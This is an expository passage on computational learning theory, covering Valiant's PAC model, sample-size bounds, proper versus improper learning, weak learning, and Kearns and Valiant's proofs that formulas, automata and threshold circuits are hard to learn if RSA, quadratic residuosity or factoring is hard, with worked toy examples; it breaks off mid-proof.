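# Cryptographic limits on learning, the PAC model and what boosting can guarantee

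## Valiant's model of learning from examples

Computational learning theory is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies which rules a computer can learn from examples and how much data and computing time it needs. Leslie Valiant introduced the field's standard model in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He treated learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming, and asked which programs a machine can acquire this way in a feasible number of steps. Researchers now call the model probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Mark Gold had already studied learning as a question about computability in the 1960s, and Vladimir Vapnik had built a statistical theory of it. According to Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Valiant's model was new in making both computing time and quantity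 of data central.

A model this precise also allows proofs that no efficient algorithm can learn certain rules. In 1984 Valiant suggested that such proofs might come from cryptography. A cipher with a fixed key is an easily computed function, and a good cipher withstands an attacker who sees the encryptions of many messages the attacker chose. If the attacker cannot even approximate the function, then it is a simple rule that nobody can learn efficiently from its values. Valiant called this circumstantial evidence. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (presented in 1989, published in full in 1994), turned it into theorems about rules much simpler than ciphers, such as Boolean formulas of modest size.

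### The definition

An instance is an object that the learner has to classify. Here it is nearly always a string of n bits, each recording whether the object has some attribute, such as being red or being made of metal. The target is an unknown rule f that labels every instance 1 or 0, and instances labeled 1 are called positive. The learner knows a concept class C, which is a set of possible rules that includes f.

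Data come from an example oracle. On each call the oracle draws an instance x from a probability distribution D, independently of earlier calls, and returns the pair (x, f(x)). After some number m of calls the learner outputs a hypothesis h, which is its own rule for labelling instances. The error of h is the chance that it disagrees with the target on a fresh draw:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

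An algorithm PAC learns C if, for every target f in C, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a hypothesis with error at most ε. It is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and, where the rules in the class vary in length, the size of the target. Theorists usually treat polynomial time as feasible, so n³ steps count as feasible but 2ⁿ steps do not. When they call a class learnable, they usually mean learnable in polynomial time.

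The parameters ε and δ cover different kinds of failure. Some instances may be so rare that no reasonable sample contains them, so a learner cannot expect to be exactly right, and ε sets how much error is tolerable. The sample may also be so unrepresentative that even approximate correctness is out of reach, and δ limits how often that may happen. Reducing δ is simpler than reducing ε. If a learner succeeds only some constant fraction of the time, one can run it on the order of log(1/δ) times and then use a few fresh examples to pick the best of its hypotheses.

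The distribution D is arbitrary, and the learner receives no description of it. Servedio justifies this on the grounds that little may be known about the settings in which a learner will have to perform. Requiring the learner to succeed under any D is reasonable only because the same D both supplies the examples and measures the error. A learner will probably never see an instance of tiny probability, but a mistake on that instance adds almost nothing to its error. Servedio compares the learner to an animal that has found out which plants are good to eat in the savannah. Its knowledge may be useless in a rain forest, and the model likewise gives no guarantee if the distribution changes after learning.

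### Learning a conjunction by crossing out

A literal is a variable or its negation, and a conjunction is an AND of literals, such as "x₁ AND NOT x₃". There are 3ⁿ conjunctions over n variables, because each variable can appear as is, appear negated or be absent. Valiant's 1984 paper contained an efficient learning algorithm for this class that is simple enough to follow by hand.

The learner starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, which is contradictory and so rejects every example. For each positive example, the learner crosses out every literal that the example makes false. It ignores negative examples. When the sample runs out, it outputs the conjunction of the remaining literals.

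Suppose that n = 4 and the target is "x₁ AND NOT x₃". The first positive example is 1100, so x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ and x₄ are false. The learner crosses out NOT x₁, NOT x₂, x₃ and x₄, which leaves "x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄". The second positive example, 1001, contradicts x₂ and NOT x₄. The learner crosses these out too, and the hypothesis then equals the target.

The method never deletes a literal of the target, because every positive example makes all of the target's literals true. The hypothesis therefore contains every literal of the target, so it rejects every negative instance. It also accepts every positive example in the sample, because the method has deleted any literal that one of them contradicts. The hypothesis thus agrees with the whole sample, a property theorists call consistency. Its only possible mistake is to reject a new positive instance, which happens when the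 instance contradicts a literal outside the target that remains in the hypothesis.

### How many examples are enough

A hypothesis can agree with past examples and still be inaccurate on future ones. A short counting argument links agreement to accuracy for any finite set H of hypotheses.

Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A given bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. The chance that any of them agrees with the entire sample is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this to be no larger than δ and solving for m gives

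m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every consistent hypothesis in H has error at most ε. The guarantee therefore holds however the learner finds a consistent hypothesis.

For conjunctions over 10 variables, |H| is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or 140 examples. Including the self-contradictory starting hypothesis in |H| does not change this figure. With 100 variables, the bound is 1,129 examples, even though there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible instances. In the 10-variable case, making δ a hundred times smaller raises the bound only to 186, while making ε ten times smaller raises it to 1,399.

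The logarithm of |H| is roughly the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis down, so the bound, often called Occam's razor, favours short hypotheses. *Occam's razor* (1987) showed that a class is learnable whenever a polynomial-time method can find, for any set of observations, a consistent hypothesis that is nearly as short as possible. For infinite classes |H| can be infinite, which makes the bound uninformative, so Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), replaced the count with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of instances that rules in the class can label in every possible way. They proved that some number of examples suffices for all distributions if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. For a finite class, the dimension is at most log₂|C|.

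The bound also applies to a very rich class, the Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates in which the output of one gate can feed several others, and its size is the number of gates. Any yes-or-no computation that runs in polynomial time has an equivalent circuit of polynomial size, so these circuits cover everything a learner could reasonably hope to learn. A circuit with s gates on n variables can be specified by listing each gate's type and the two places its inputs come from, so there are at most (3(n + s)²)ˢ such circuits. The logarithm of this number is s·ln(3(n + s)²), which is polynomial in n and s. With 100 variables and 1,000 gates, about 151,000 examples are enough for 90% accuracy at the same confidence as before.

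A learner for circuits can thus get enough data, but it still has to find a circuit that fits. Trying them all would mean checking a number of circuits that is about 6,560 digits long. Faster methods may exist, and nobody can rule them out without unproven assumptions. As Servedio points out, if P = NP (meaning that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly), then a polynomial-time algorithm could always find a consistent circuit, and the whole class would be learnable. Every proof that circuits, or simpler classes of the same general kind, are hard to learn must therefore assume at least that P ≠ NP, and the cryptographic proofs assume more.

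### Proper and improper learning

A proper learner must output a hypothesis from the concept class, while an improper learner may output any hypothesis that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Improper learning still needs some such limit on evaluation time, because otherwise a learner could return its sample with an instruction to search for a consistent circuit for each prediction, which would move all the work from learning to predicting.

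The difference between proper and improper learning can decide whether a class is learnable. DNF formulas provide an example. A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, and each AND is called a term, so "(x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃ AND x₅)" has two terms. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), Pitt and Valiant proved that properly learning DNF formulas with at most three terms is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient proper learner would yield efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP. Their proof used a generalised colouring problem that also covers formulas with two terms, but for three terms the familiar graph colouring problem suffices.

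Graph 3-colouring is the problem of deciding whether the points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It is NP-complete, as hard as any problem in NP. A graph with n points becomes a learning problem with n variables, one per point. Each point i gives a positive example with a 0 in position i and 1s everywhere else. Each line between points i and j gives a negative example with 0s in positions i and j and 1s everywhere else.

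If the graph has a valid colouring, then a three-term formula fits all these examples. The term for red is the AND of all variables whose points are not red, and the terms for the other two colours are built the same way. The positive example for a red point satisfies the red term, because its only 0 is in a variable that the term omits. A negative example satisfies no term, because its two 0s are in variables whose points have different colours, and every term contains at least one of those variables. For a triangle with one point of each colour, the formula is (x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₂). It accepts the positive examples 011, 101 and 110 and rejects the negative examples 001, 010 and 100.

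Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples gives a valid colouring, in which each point's colour is set by the first term that its positive example satisfies. Suppose two joined points i and j got the same colour. Their shared term is true when only xᵢ is 0 and also when only xⱼ is 0, so it cannot contain xᵢ, xⱼ or any negated variable. It is therefore still true when only xᵢ and xⱼ are 0. But that is the negative example for the line between i and j, so the formula would not fit the examples.

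Suppose a proper learner is given these examples, drawn uniformly at random, with ε set below one divided by the number of examples. Misclassifying even one example would make the error greater than ε. If a colouring exists, the learner must therefore, with high probability, return a formula that fits every example, and that formula gives a colouring. If no colouring exists, no formula fits every example. Running the learner and testing its formula on every example would therefore solve an NP-complete problem. Pitt and Valiant found that four-term formulas remain hard to learn even when the hypothesis may have five terms. They also noted that proofs of this type show hardness only for particular distributions. Learning may still be easy for the distributions that occur naturally.

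Yet the same class is easy for an improper learner. Multiplying out an OR of three terms gives a 3-CNF formula, which is an AND of clauses that are each an OR of three literals, one from each term. The learner can treat every possible clause of at most three literals as a new variable and run the crossing-out method on those variables. The new variables depend on one another in complicated ways, but the method still works because the conjunction learner works for every distribution.

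The improper learner avoids an intractable search but uses more examples than the problem strictly requires, at least by the counting bound. Over 10 variables there are at most 3³⁰ three-term formulas, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 a learner that could search them would need 360 examples. The improper learner chooses among sets of clauses instead. There are 1,160 possible clauses, hence 2¹¹⁶⁰ sets, and the bound rises to 8,071.

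Kearns and Valiant concluded from such cases that a proof that one form of hypothesis is hard to find shows little about whether a class is learnable, because another form may work. They regarded the question as settled only when someone finds an efficient learning algorithm or proves that no efficient algorithm can learn the class with any efficiently evaluatable hypotheses. Such a proof is called a representation-independent hardness result, and all the cryptographic results have this form.

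### Valiant's original rules

The model that Valiant described in 1984 differed slightly from today's. Its learner received only positive examples, from a routine called EXAMPLES. It could also call a second routine, ORACLE, to check whether an instance of its own choosing was positive; such calls are now known as membership queries. Instances could be partial, with each variable set to 1, 0 or * (undetermined), and a partial instance counted as positive only if every way of filling in the stars gave a positive one. Valiant wanted a system with an enormous number of variables to learn a new concept with computational effort that depended only on the variables determined in natural examples of it.

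The hypothesis had to come from the same class as the target, and it could miss some positive instances but never accept a negative one. The error and the probability of failure each had to be at most 1/h, where h was a single parameter. Valiant gave algorithms for three classes under variants of these rules. The algorithm for formulas in conjunctive normal form with at most k literals per clause needed only positive examples. The one for DNF formulas without negations also needed the oracle, and the one for formulas that use each variable once needed stronger oracles but no examples.

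Valiant mentioned that adding a distribution over negative instances would allow errors on both sides. Pitt and Valiant used that version, as did Kearns and Valiant, whose learner can draw positive and negative examples separately. David Haussler and others showed in 1988 that, for polynomial-time learning, the two-distribution version is equivalent to the modern definition, which uses a single distribution D.

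The question of which classes are learnable under the original rules remained open for four decades. In May 2026, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues answered it for bit strings in a simplified setting in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* They kept the positive examples, the membership queries and the ban on false acceptances, but they dropped partial instances, let the hypothesis lie outside the class, and counted only examples and queries, not computing time.

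Hanneke and colleagues state their condition in terms of certificates. Let S be any set of instances that some rule in the class accepts in full. A certificate for S is a plan for questioning the oracle, in which each question may depend on earlier answers, such that every rule in the class that fits the answers accepts all of S. They proved that a class is learnable exactly when every such S has a certificate whose number of questions is polynomial in the number of bits. The corresponding learner draws a sample, asks the questions in its certificate, and then accepts only the instances that every rule in the class that fits the answers accepts. The target is one of these rules, so the learner never accepts a negative instance.

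Learnability in Valiant's model is strictly harder to achieve than PAC learnability and strictly easier than learning from positive examples without queries. The gap with PAC learning appears in the class that contains the rule accepting every string and, for each string, the rule rejecting only that string. This class has VC dimension 1, so a PAC learner needs very few examples. A learner in Valiant's model must not accept the rejected string, if there is one, and cannot find it among 2ⁿ candidates with polynomially many queries. Halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, are not learnable in Valiant's model for the same reason, although they are a standard example of an efficiently PAC learnable class. These obstacles come from a lack of information and would stop even a learner with unlimited computing power, whereas cryptographic obstacles stop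 only learners with limited computing power.

### Weak learning

Kearns and Valiant also defined a much less ambitious goal. A weak learner for C must meet the same requirements as a PAC learner, for every target and every distribution, except that its hypothesis may have error as high as 1/2 − γ. The advantage γ is the amount by which accuracy exceeds one half, and it must be at least 1/p(n) for some fixed polynomial p. With γ = 1/n, an accuracy of 51% is enough for 100 variables and 50.01% for 10,000. Ordinary PAC learning is called strong learning when the two might be confused.

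The polynomial limit on γ keeps the definition from being trivial. Under the uniform distribution, an algorithm that memorises m examples and guesses at random on everything else already has an advantage of about m/2ⁿ⁺¹. A learner can detect an advantage γ of one over a polynomial, since about 1/γ² examples are enough to distinguish it from chance.

Kearns and Valiant introduced the notion of weak learning to state their negative results as strongly as possible, because if even weak learning is intractable, no relaxation of the accuracy requirement will make learning tractable. Later work on boosting answered a separate question by showing that weak learning is no easier than strong learning.

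### Function classes and cryptographic terms

A Boolean formula combines variables with AND, OR and NOT, as a circuit does, but uses each intermediate result only once, so it can be written on one line with brackets. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. A decision tree tests one variable at a time, with each result determining the next test, and gives a label when it reaches a leaf.

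Several of these classes contain others. A decision tree can be written as a DNF formula with one term for each path that ends in the label 1, every DNF formula is a Boolean formula, and every Boolean formula is a circuit. An improper learner for a large class also learns the smaller classes within it, so if a small class is hard for improper learners, any larger class that contains it is hard for them too. Kearns and Valiant therefore looked for the simplest functions that cryptography could show to be hard to learn.

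The cryptographic limits on learning are based on one-way functions and trapdoor functions. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody has published a polynomial-time method for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Whether one-way functions exist is unproven, and a proof that they do would also prove that P ≠ NP. A trapdoor function is a one-way function with a secret key that makes inversion easy. Its owner can publish a program for computing the function and keep the key private. The inverse then has a small circuit, which the owner can write down. Everyone else can produce as many examples of the inverse as they like, by choosing inputs and computing the outputs, but they still can't invert the function.

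## How Kearns and Valiant turned code-breaking into a learning problem

The class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits was the first that cryptography showed to be unlearnable. The proof came out of *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), which had a different aim. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali wanted functions that are quick to compute but look random to anyone with limited computing time. They circulated the result as an MIT memo in November 1983, and Valiant drew on it in his 1984 paper. Their epigraph is a challenge from Alan Turing, whose small program on a Manchester computer answered one sixteen-figure number with another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies "to be able to predict any replies to untried values".

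### Pseudorandom functions and circuits

A pseudorandom function family contains, for each length k, one function for each k-bit key. Each function maps k-bit strings to k-bit strings, and anyone who has the key can compute it in polynomial time. Writing down a truly random function takes k·2ᵏ bits, which is about 21 million for k = 20, while the key takes 20. By definition, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a function with a random key from a truly random function, even if it can choose the inputs at which it gets the function's values.

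Goldreich and colleagues built such a family from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches k random bits into 2k bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. To evaluate the function with key s at the point x, one runs the generator on s and keeps the left half of the output if the first bit of x is 0, and the right half if it is 1. One then runs the generator on that half, chooses again according to the second bit of x, and so on. The string that remains after k rounds is the value of the function. The key determines a binary tree with 2ᵏ leaves, and each evaluation follows one path from the root to a leaf.

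Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The 1986 paper relied on a theorem of Leonid Levin about functions that stay hard to invert when applied repeatedly, and later work extended the result to every one-way function.

Servedio explains why learning such functions is hard. Let the label of x be the first bit of the function's value, and suppose an efficient learner could predict this label slightly better than chance. One can run the learner on an unknown function and check its hypothesis on fresh random points. If the function comes from the family, the hypothesis beats chance, but if the function is truly random, the labels at unseen points are independent coin flips, and no hypothesis can predict them better than chance. The check would therefore distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out.

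Every function in the family has a polynomial-size circuit. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn such circuits even weakly. This remains true when the examples are uniformly distributed and the learner can make membership queries.

The result has few implications for simpler rules. Each evaluation takes k runs of the generator, and each run needs the output of the one before. Nothing in the construction suggests that a short Boolean formula or a small automaton could do this. Kearns and Valiant saw a large gap in computing power between general circuits and the classes that learning theorists were studying.

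### The eavesdropper as a learner

To reach those classes, they started from public-key encryption instead. Alice publishes a trapdoor function f, and Bob sends her a message x encrypted as f(x). An eavesdropper, Eve, sees f(x) but cannot recover x. But she can encrypt her own messages, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a labelled example of the decryption function. If an efficient algorithm could learn decryption from such pairs, Eve could use its hypothesis to read Bob's messages.

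Kearns and Valiant contrasted this with the one-time pad, an older method in which Alice and Bob meet in private and agree on a long table of random bits. Bob hides each bit of his message by combining it with the next bit of the table. Eve cannot learn to decrypt these messages either, but only because no compact rule exists. Public-key decryption does have a small circuit, so by the counting bound Eve can get enough data to learn it, and the only thing she lacks is a fast way to use that data.

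To turn this idea into a theorem about formulas, Kearns and Valiant had to replace decryption, which outputs a long string, with a function that outputs one bit and is simple enough for a formula to compute. They did this for three cryptographic problems, and the proof for RSA shows the method most clearly.

### The RSA concept and its examples

In RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1978, Alice picks two primes p and q of l bits each and computes N = pq. She also picks an exponent e that has no factor in common with (p − 1)(q − 1), and publishes N and e. A message is a number x smaller than N, and its ciphertext is xᵉ mod N, the remainder when xᵉ is divided by N. Because Alice knows p and q, she can compute a secret exponent d such that ed leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). She recovers x by raising the ciphertext to the power d modulo N.

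If p = 11 and q = 13, then N = 143 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 120. With e = 7, the secret exponent is d = 103, because 7 × 103 = 721 = 6 × 120 + 1. The message 9 encrypts to 9⁷ mod 143 = 48.

The concept class contains one concept for each key (p, q, e). Each concept takes a ciphertext and outputs the last bit of the message, which is 1 if the message is odd and 0 if it is even. An example lists the ciphertext y and its repeated squares y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all modulo N, followed by N and e. The list of powers has ⌈log₂ N⌉ + 1 numbers, or nine for N = 143. Here are three examples for the key with N = 143 and e = 7, with those two numbers left out.

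| Message | Ciphertext and its repeated squares, mod 143 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 48, 16, 113, 42, 48, 16, 113, 42, 48 | 1 |
| 2 | 128, 82, 3, 9, 81, 126, 3, 9, 81 | 0 |
| 5 | 47, 64, 92, 27, 14, 53, 92, 27, 14 | 1 |

The learner receives the second and third columns but not the first. The lists soon start to repeat because the modulus is tiny. With eight bits per number, an example for this key is 88 bits long. Kearns's *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning* (1990) gives the general length as 4l² + 6l bits, which is about 4.2 million bits for a modulus of 2,048 bits. This is large, but the proof requires only that the length be polynomial in the length of the key, and it is.

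Suppose an efficient weak learner exists for this class. Eve knows N and e but not p, q or d. To give the learner a positive example, she picks a random odd message, encrypts it, repeatedly squares the ciphertext and attaches the label 1. For a negative example, she does the same with a random even message and the label 0. She can therefore supply examples of the target concept with exactly the right distribution, even though she cannot compute the concept. A distribution-free learner must succeed on every distribution, including this one.

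The learner therefore produces a hypothesis that predicts the last bit of a random message from its ciphertext with probability at least 1/2 + γ, where γ is at least one over a polynomial. Eve can apply it to ciphertexts that Bob sends, because she can compute their squares too.

This simulation would not work for a learner that makes membership queries, because Eve would have to know the last bit of a message she had not picked to answer a query about a ciphertext the learner chose.

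### From a weak hypothesis to the whole message

Eve now has a slight advantage in guessing a single bit. The proof must show that this damages RSA, since a cryptosystem could leak one bit of every message and still hide the rest. It relies on a theorem from *RSA and Rabin Functions* (Alexi, Chor and colleagues, 1988), which shows that predicting the last bit with any polynomial advantage is as hard as recovering the whole message.

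The theorem is easy to see for a predictor that never errs. In RSA, the ciphertext of a product is the product of the ciphertexts modulo N, so anyone who has the ciphertext of x can compute the ciphertext of 2x mod N without knowing x. If x is less than N/2, then 2x mod N is 2x, which is even. If x is greater than N/2, then 2x mod N is 2x − N, which is odd because N is odd. Eve can therefore use the last bit of 2x mod N to determine which half of the range contains x, and each further doubling halves the range again.

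For the ciphertext 48, the last bits for 2x, 4x, 8x and so on up to 256x are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. These eight answers place x between 8.94 and 9.50, so the message is 9.

A predictor that is right 51% of the time is too unreliable for this search, because a single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. Asking again does not help, since the predictor may give the same wrong answer every time. Its accuracy is an average over random ciphertexts, and it may fail on the ones this search uses. Eve needs a way to turn each question into questions about many random ciphertexts.

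Ben-Or, Chor and Shamir had found a method that uses a predictor of a number's last bit. Suppose Eve wants to know whether an unknown number y is odd, where y is a multiple of x modulo N and small compared with N. She picks a random multiple z of x and uses the predictor to guess the last bits of z and z + y. Unless z + y reaches N, which is unlikely for small y, the true bits are equal exactly when y is even. Eve repeats this with many values of z and takes a majority vote. But each comparison uses two predictions, so their errors can add up. If the predictor is wrong a quarter of the time, the comparison may be wrong half the time, which makes the vote worthless. The method therefore needed accuracy above 75%. Later refinements lowered this to 73.2% and then 72.5%, still far from an arbitrarily small advantage over guessing.

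Alexi and colleagues removed the doubling of errors by asking for only one of the two bits. Eve must then already know the last bits of many random-looking points. She picks two random multiples of x, say u and v, and uses the points u + v, u + 2v, u + 3v and so on, modulo N. She does not know u or v, but she can try every combination of their last bits and approximate positions between 0 and N. There are only polynomially many combinations, and the correct one gives her the last bits of nearly all the points. Any two of the points are statistically independent, which is enough for the majority vote to be reliable. With one prediction per comparison, any advantage of at least one over a polynomial suffices.

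Eve then uses the parity test to run an algorithm for greatest common divisors. She chooses random numbers a and b and runs the algorithm on ax and bx modulo N, without knowing either value. The algorithm needs only parity tests, additions, subtractions and halvings, and Eve can do the arithmetic on the ciphertexts. Two large random numbers have no common factor with probability 6/π², or about 61%. In that case the algorithm ends with a number c for which cx equals 1 modulo N. Eve recognises this outcome because the ciphertext of 1 is 1, and she recovers x by inverting c modulo N.

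One run makes at most 6n + 3 parity tests for an n-bit modulus, or 12,291 for 2,048 bits. The tests are reliable only when ax and bx are both small, so Eve has to try many choices of a and b, but the expected number is still polynomial. Fischlin and Schnorr's *Stronger Security Proofs for RSA and Rabin Bits* (2000) later gave a simpler proof with a tighter relation between the two tasks.

A weak learner for the RSA concepts would thus decrypt RSA messages. The theorem of Alexi and colleagues lets Kearns and Valiant rule out weak learning here as well as strong learning.

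### Why the examples list the squares

The squares are included to make decryption easier for someone who has the key. The argument so far would be the same if Eve had trained the learner on ciphertexts alone.

The usual way to compute yᵈ mod N is to square y repeatedly and multiply the powers that correspond to the 1s in d's binary form. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so a 2,048-bit modulus means about 2,000 multiplications in sequence. A circuit that works this way is very deep, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

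If the squares are already in the input, only the final multiplication remains. In the toy case, 103 = 64 + 32 + 4 + 2 + 1. The circuit for this key therefore takes the entries for the 64th, 32nd, 4th, 2nd and 1st powers from the list and computes

113 · 16 · 113 · 16 · 48 mod 143 = 9.

It outputs 1, the last bit of 9. The choice of entries depends only on d, so it is part of the circuit's wiring.

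Multiplying 2,048 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds, since each round halves the number remaining. Beame, Cook and Hoover improved on this in 1986 with circuits that compute the whole product in depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. They did the same for division, which gives the remainder modulo N. The RSA concepts therefore belong to NC¹, the class of functions computed by polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, built from NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates.

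Adding the squares doesn't weaken security, because anyone can compute them from the ciphertext and N. Eve could construct the longer examples from the shorter ones, so she could use any learner that succeeds with the longer ones. Servedio quotes Dana Angluin's description of the squarings as "computationally onerous but cryptographically irrelevant". The trick works only because the PAC model allows any distribution. Almost no strings of the right length are lists of repeated squares, and the hard distribution gives probability zero to those that aren't.

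### Formulas, automata and threshold circuits

One can unfold a circuit of logarithmic depth into a Boolean formula of polynomial size. Wherever a gate feeds several others, each of them gets its own copy of that gate and everything below it. A circuit of depth D with two-input gates becomes a formula with at most 2ᴰ inputs. If D is c·log₂ n for a constant c, then 2ᴰ is nᶜ, which is polynomial in n. The logarithmic depth matters because unfolding a circuit of depth n could give a formula of exponential size.

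Kearns and Valiant concluded that a weak learner for Boolean formulas of some fixed polynomial size would break RSA. They extended the result to formulas without negations in which each variable appears at most once. This restriction does not help the learner, because new variables can stand in for repeated and negated ones. For example, setting y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂, y₃ = NOT x₁ and y₄ = x₃ turns "(x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃)" into "(y₁ AND y₂) OR (y₃ AND y₄)". Eve does not know which variables the hidden formula uses, but she can include enough copies of every variable and its negation to cover all possibilities. The copies are perfectly correlated, but a distribution-free learner must handle that.

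A reduction by Pitt and Warmuth extends the result to finite automata. An automaton reads each input bit only once, but a formula can use the same variable in many places, so the reduction again uses copies of the input. Suppose a formula contains s literals, with all negations applied directly to variables. An automaton that reads s copies of the input in a row can evaluate the formula from left to right, skipping any part whose value no longer matters. It checks the first literal in the first copy, the second literal in the second copy if it still needs to, and so on. It only has to track its position and which literal comes next, so about s²n states are enough.

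A weak learner for such automata would therefore learn formulas, and so break RSA. These automata need to accept only strings of one fixed length, so they are acyclic, meaning they contain no loops. Earlier results had shown that it is hard to find a small automaton that fits the data, but had left open whether a learner could succeed with some other form of hypothesis. This proof shows that it cannot if RSA is secure.

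The third class consists of constant-depth threshold circuits. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least t of them are 1, for some fixed t. Kearns and Valiant describe circuits of these gates as a simplified form of neural network. Threshold gates are well suited to counting, and therefore to arithmetic. Using earlier constructions, Kearns and Valiant showed that a threshold circuit can do the final multiplication in a fixed number of layers, however long the numbers are. So if RSA is secure, even a polynomial-size network with a fixed number of layers can compute a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

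These theorems show that hard cases exist, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn every formula under every distribution. The hard targets are formulas, automata and networks with an RSA key built into them, and the examples are encoded ciphertexts. The proofs give no reason to think that a formula is hard to learn when it describes, say, which patients respond to a drug.

### Quadratic residues and factoring

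Kearns and Valiant proved the same results using two other problems. A learner for any of the classes would solve all three problems, so the classes are hard to learn if even one of the problems is hard.

Among the numbers that share no prime factor with N, x is a quadratic residue modulo N if it is the remainder when some square is divided by N. Anyone who knows the primes p and q can recognise residues easily. Without them, one can compute only a partial test, the Jacobi symbol. It equals −1 for half the numbers, none of which are residues. It equals +1 for the other half, of which exactly half are residues. The quadratic residue assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the residues from the non-residues in this second half noticeably better than by guessing.

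The concept labels a number in the second half 1 if it is a residue and 0 if it is not, and the examples again list repeated squares. The assumption is already about predicting one bit, so the proof does not need a theorem like that of Alexi and colleagues. Evaluating the concept with the key is easy too. The key holder multiplies listed powers to get x to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo p, which is 1 if x is a residue modulo p and −1 if it is not. The key holder then repeats the test modulo q, since x is a residue modulo N only if it passes both tests.

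Producing the examples is harder here. Positive ones are simple, because Eve can square a random number. For negative ones she needs random non-residues with Jacobi symbol +1, and the assumption is that she cannot recognise them. If she had one such non-residue u, she could multiply it by random squares to get each of the others with equal probability.

For example, when N = 21, the numbers with Jacobi symbol +1 are 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and 20, and the residues among them are 1, 4 and 16. Multiplying these residues by u = 5 gives 5, 20 and 17, which are the other three numbers in the list, the non-residues. Multiplying them by u = 4 gives 4, 16 and 1, which are the residues again, so Eve would be labelling residues as negative examples.

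Eve therefore picks u at random from the numbers with Jacobi symbol +1 and runs the learner. Half the time u is a non-residue and the training is correct. The rest of the time the hypothesis may be worthless, so she has to test it. She can measure its accuracy on residues, a₊, but has no reliable source of non-residues on which to measure its accuracy there, a₋. She can, however, draw random numbers with Jacobi symbol +1, half of which are non-residues, and measure the fraction P that the hypothesis calls positive. Since P = (a₊ + 1 − a₋)/2, it follows that

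a₋ = 1 + a₊ − 2P.

If the hypothesis is right on 60% of residues and labels 50% of all numbers positive, it is also right on 60% of non-residues. If it labels 60% of all numbers positive, it is right on only 40% of non-residues, so Eve discards it. When δ is small, the probability that at least one of ten runs produces a correctly trained hypothesis is about 99.9%.

The third problem is factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 on division by 4. The encryption function, a variant of one by Michael Rabin, squares the message modulo N and subtracts the result from N if it exceeds N/2. Messages and ciphertexts both come from the numbers below N/2 with Jacobi symbol +1, and each ciphertext has exactly one message. For the Blum integer N = 21, the messages are 1, 4 and 5. The message 1 encrypts to itself, 4 encrypts to 5 because 21 − 16 = 5, and 5 encrypts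 to 4 because 25 mod 21 = 4.

The concept is again the last bit of the message, and Eve produces examples by encrypting her own messages. Alexi and colleagues proved that predicting this bit is as hard as decrypting, and Rabin had shown that decrypting is as hard as factoring, because two different square roots of the same number can reveal the factors. For example, if Eve squares 10 modulo 21, she gets 16. A working decryption method returns the root 4, and the greatest common divisor of 10 − 4 and 21 is 3, a factor of 21. A learner for formulas could therefore be used to factor Blum integers. This is a firmer basis than RSA, because nobody has shown that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring.

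### A theorem for every trapdoor function

The three proofs follow the same plan, which Kearns and Valiant turned into a general theorem. They define a trapdoor scheme by five requirements. The first four are that one can efficiently generate pairs of public and private keys, generate messages given the public key, encrypt with the public key, and decrypt with the private key. The fifth is that any efficient attacker who has only the public key and the ciphertext of a random message has probability at least α of failing to recover the message. The theorem requires only that α be at least one over a polynomial in n, the message length, so it can apply even when an attacker usually succeeds.

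Suppose the concept class C contains, for every pair of keys and every position i, a rule that takes a ciphertext and outputs the i-th bit of the message. Then no polynomial-time algorithm can PAC learn C.

To prove this, suppose that a learner exists. An attacker can run it n times, once for each bit of the message, with ε = α/n. In the i-th run, the attacker generates random messages x′, encrypts each one with the public key k, and gives the learner the ciphertext f(k, x′) as the instance and the i-th bit of x′ as its label. (The proof printed in the paper and in Kearns's book mistakenly swaps these, using the message as the instance and a bit of the ciphertext as the label.) If a bit is so rarely 0 or so rarely 1 that a reasonable number of draws yields no examples of that value, the attacker uses a constant hypothesis for it.

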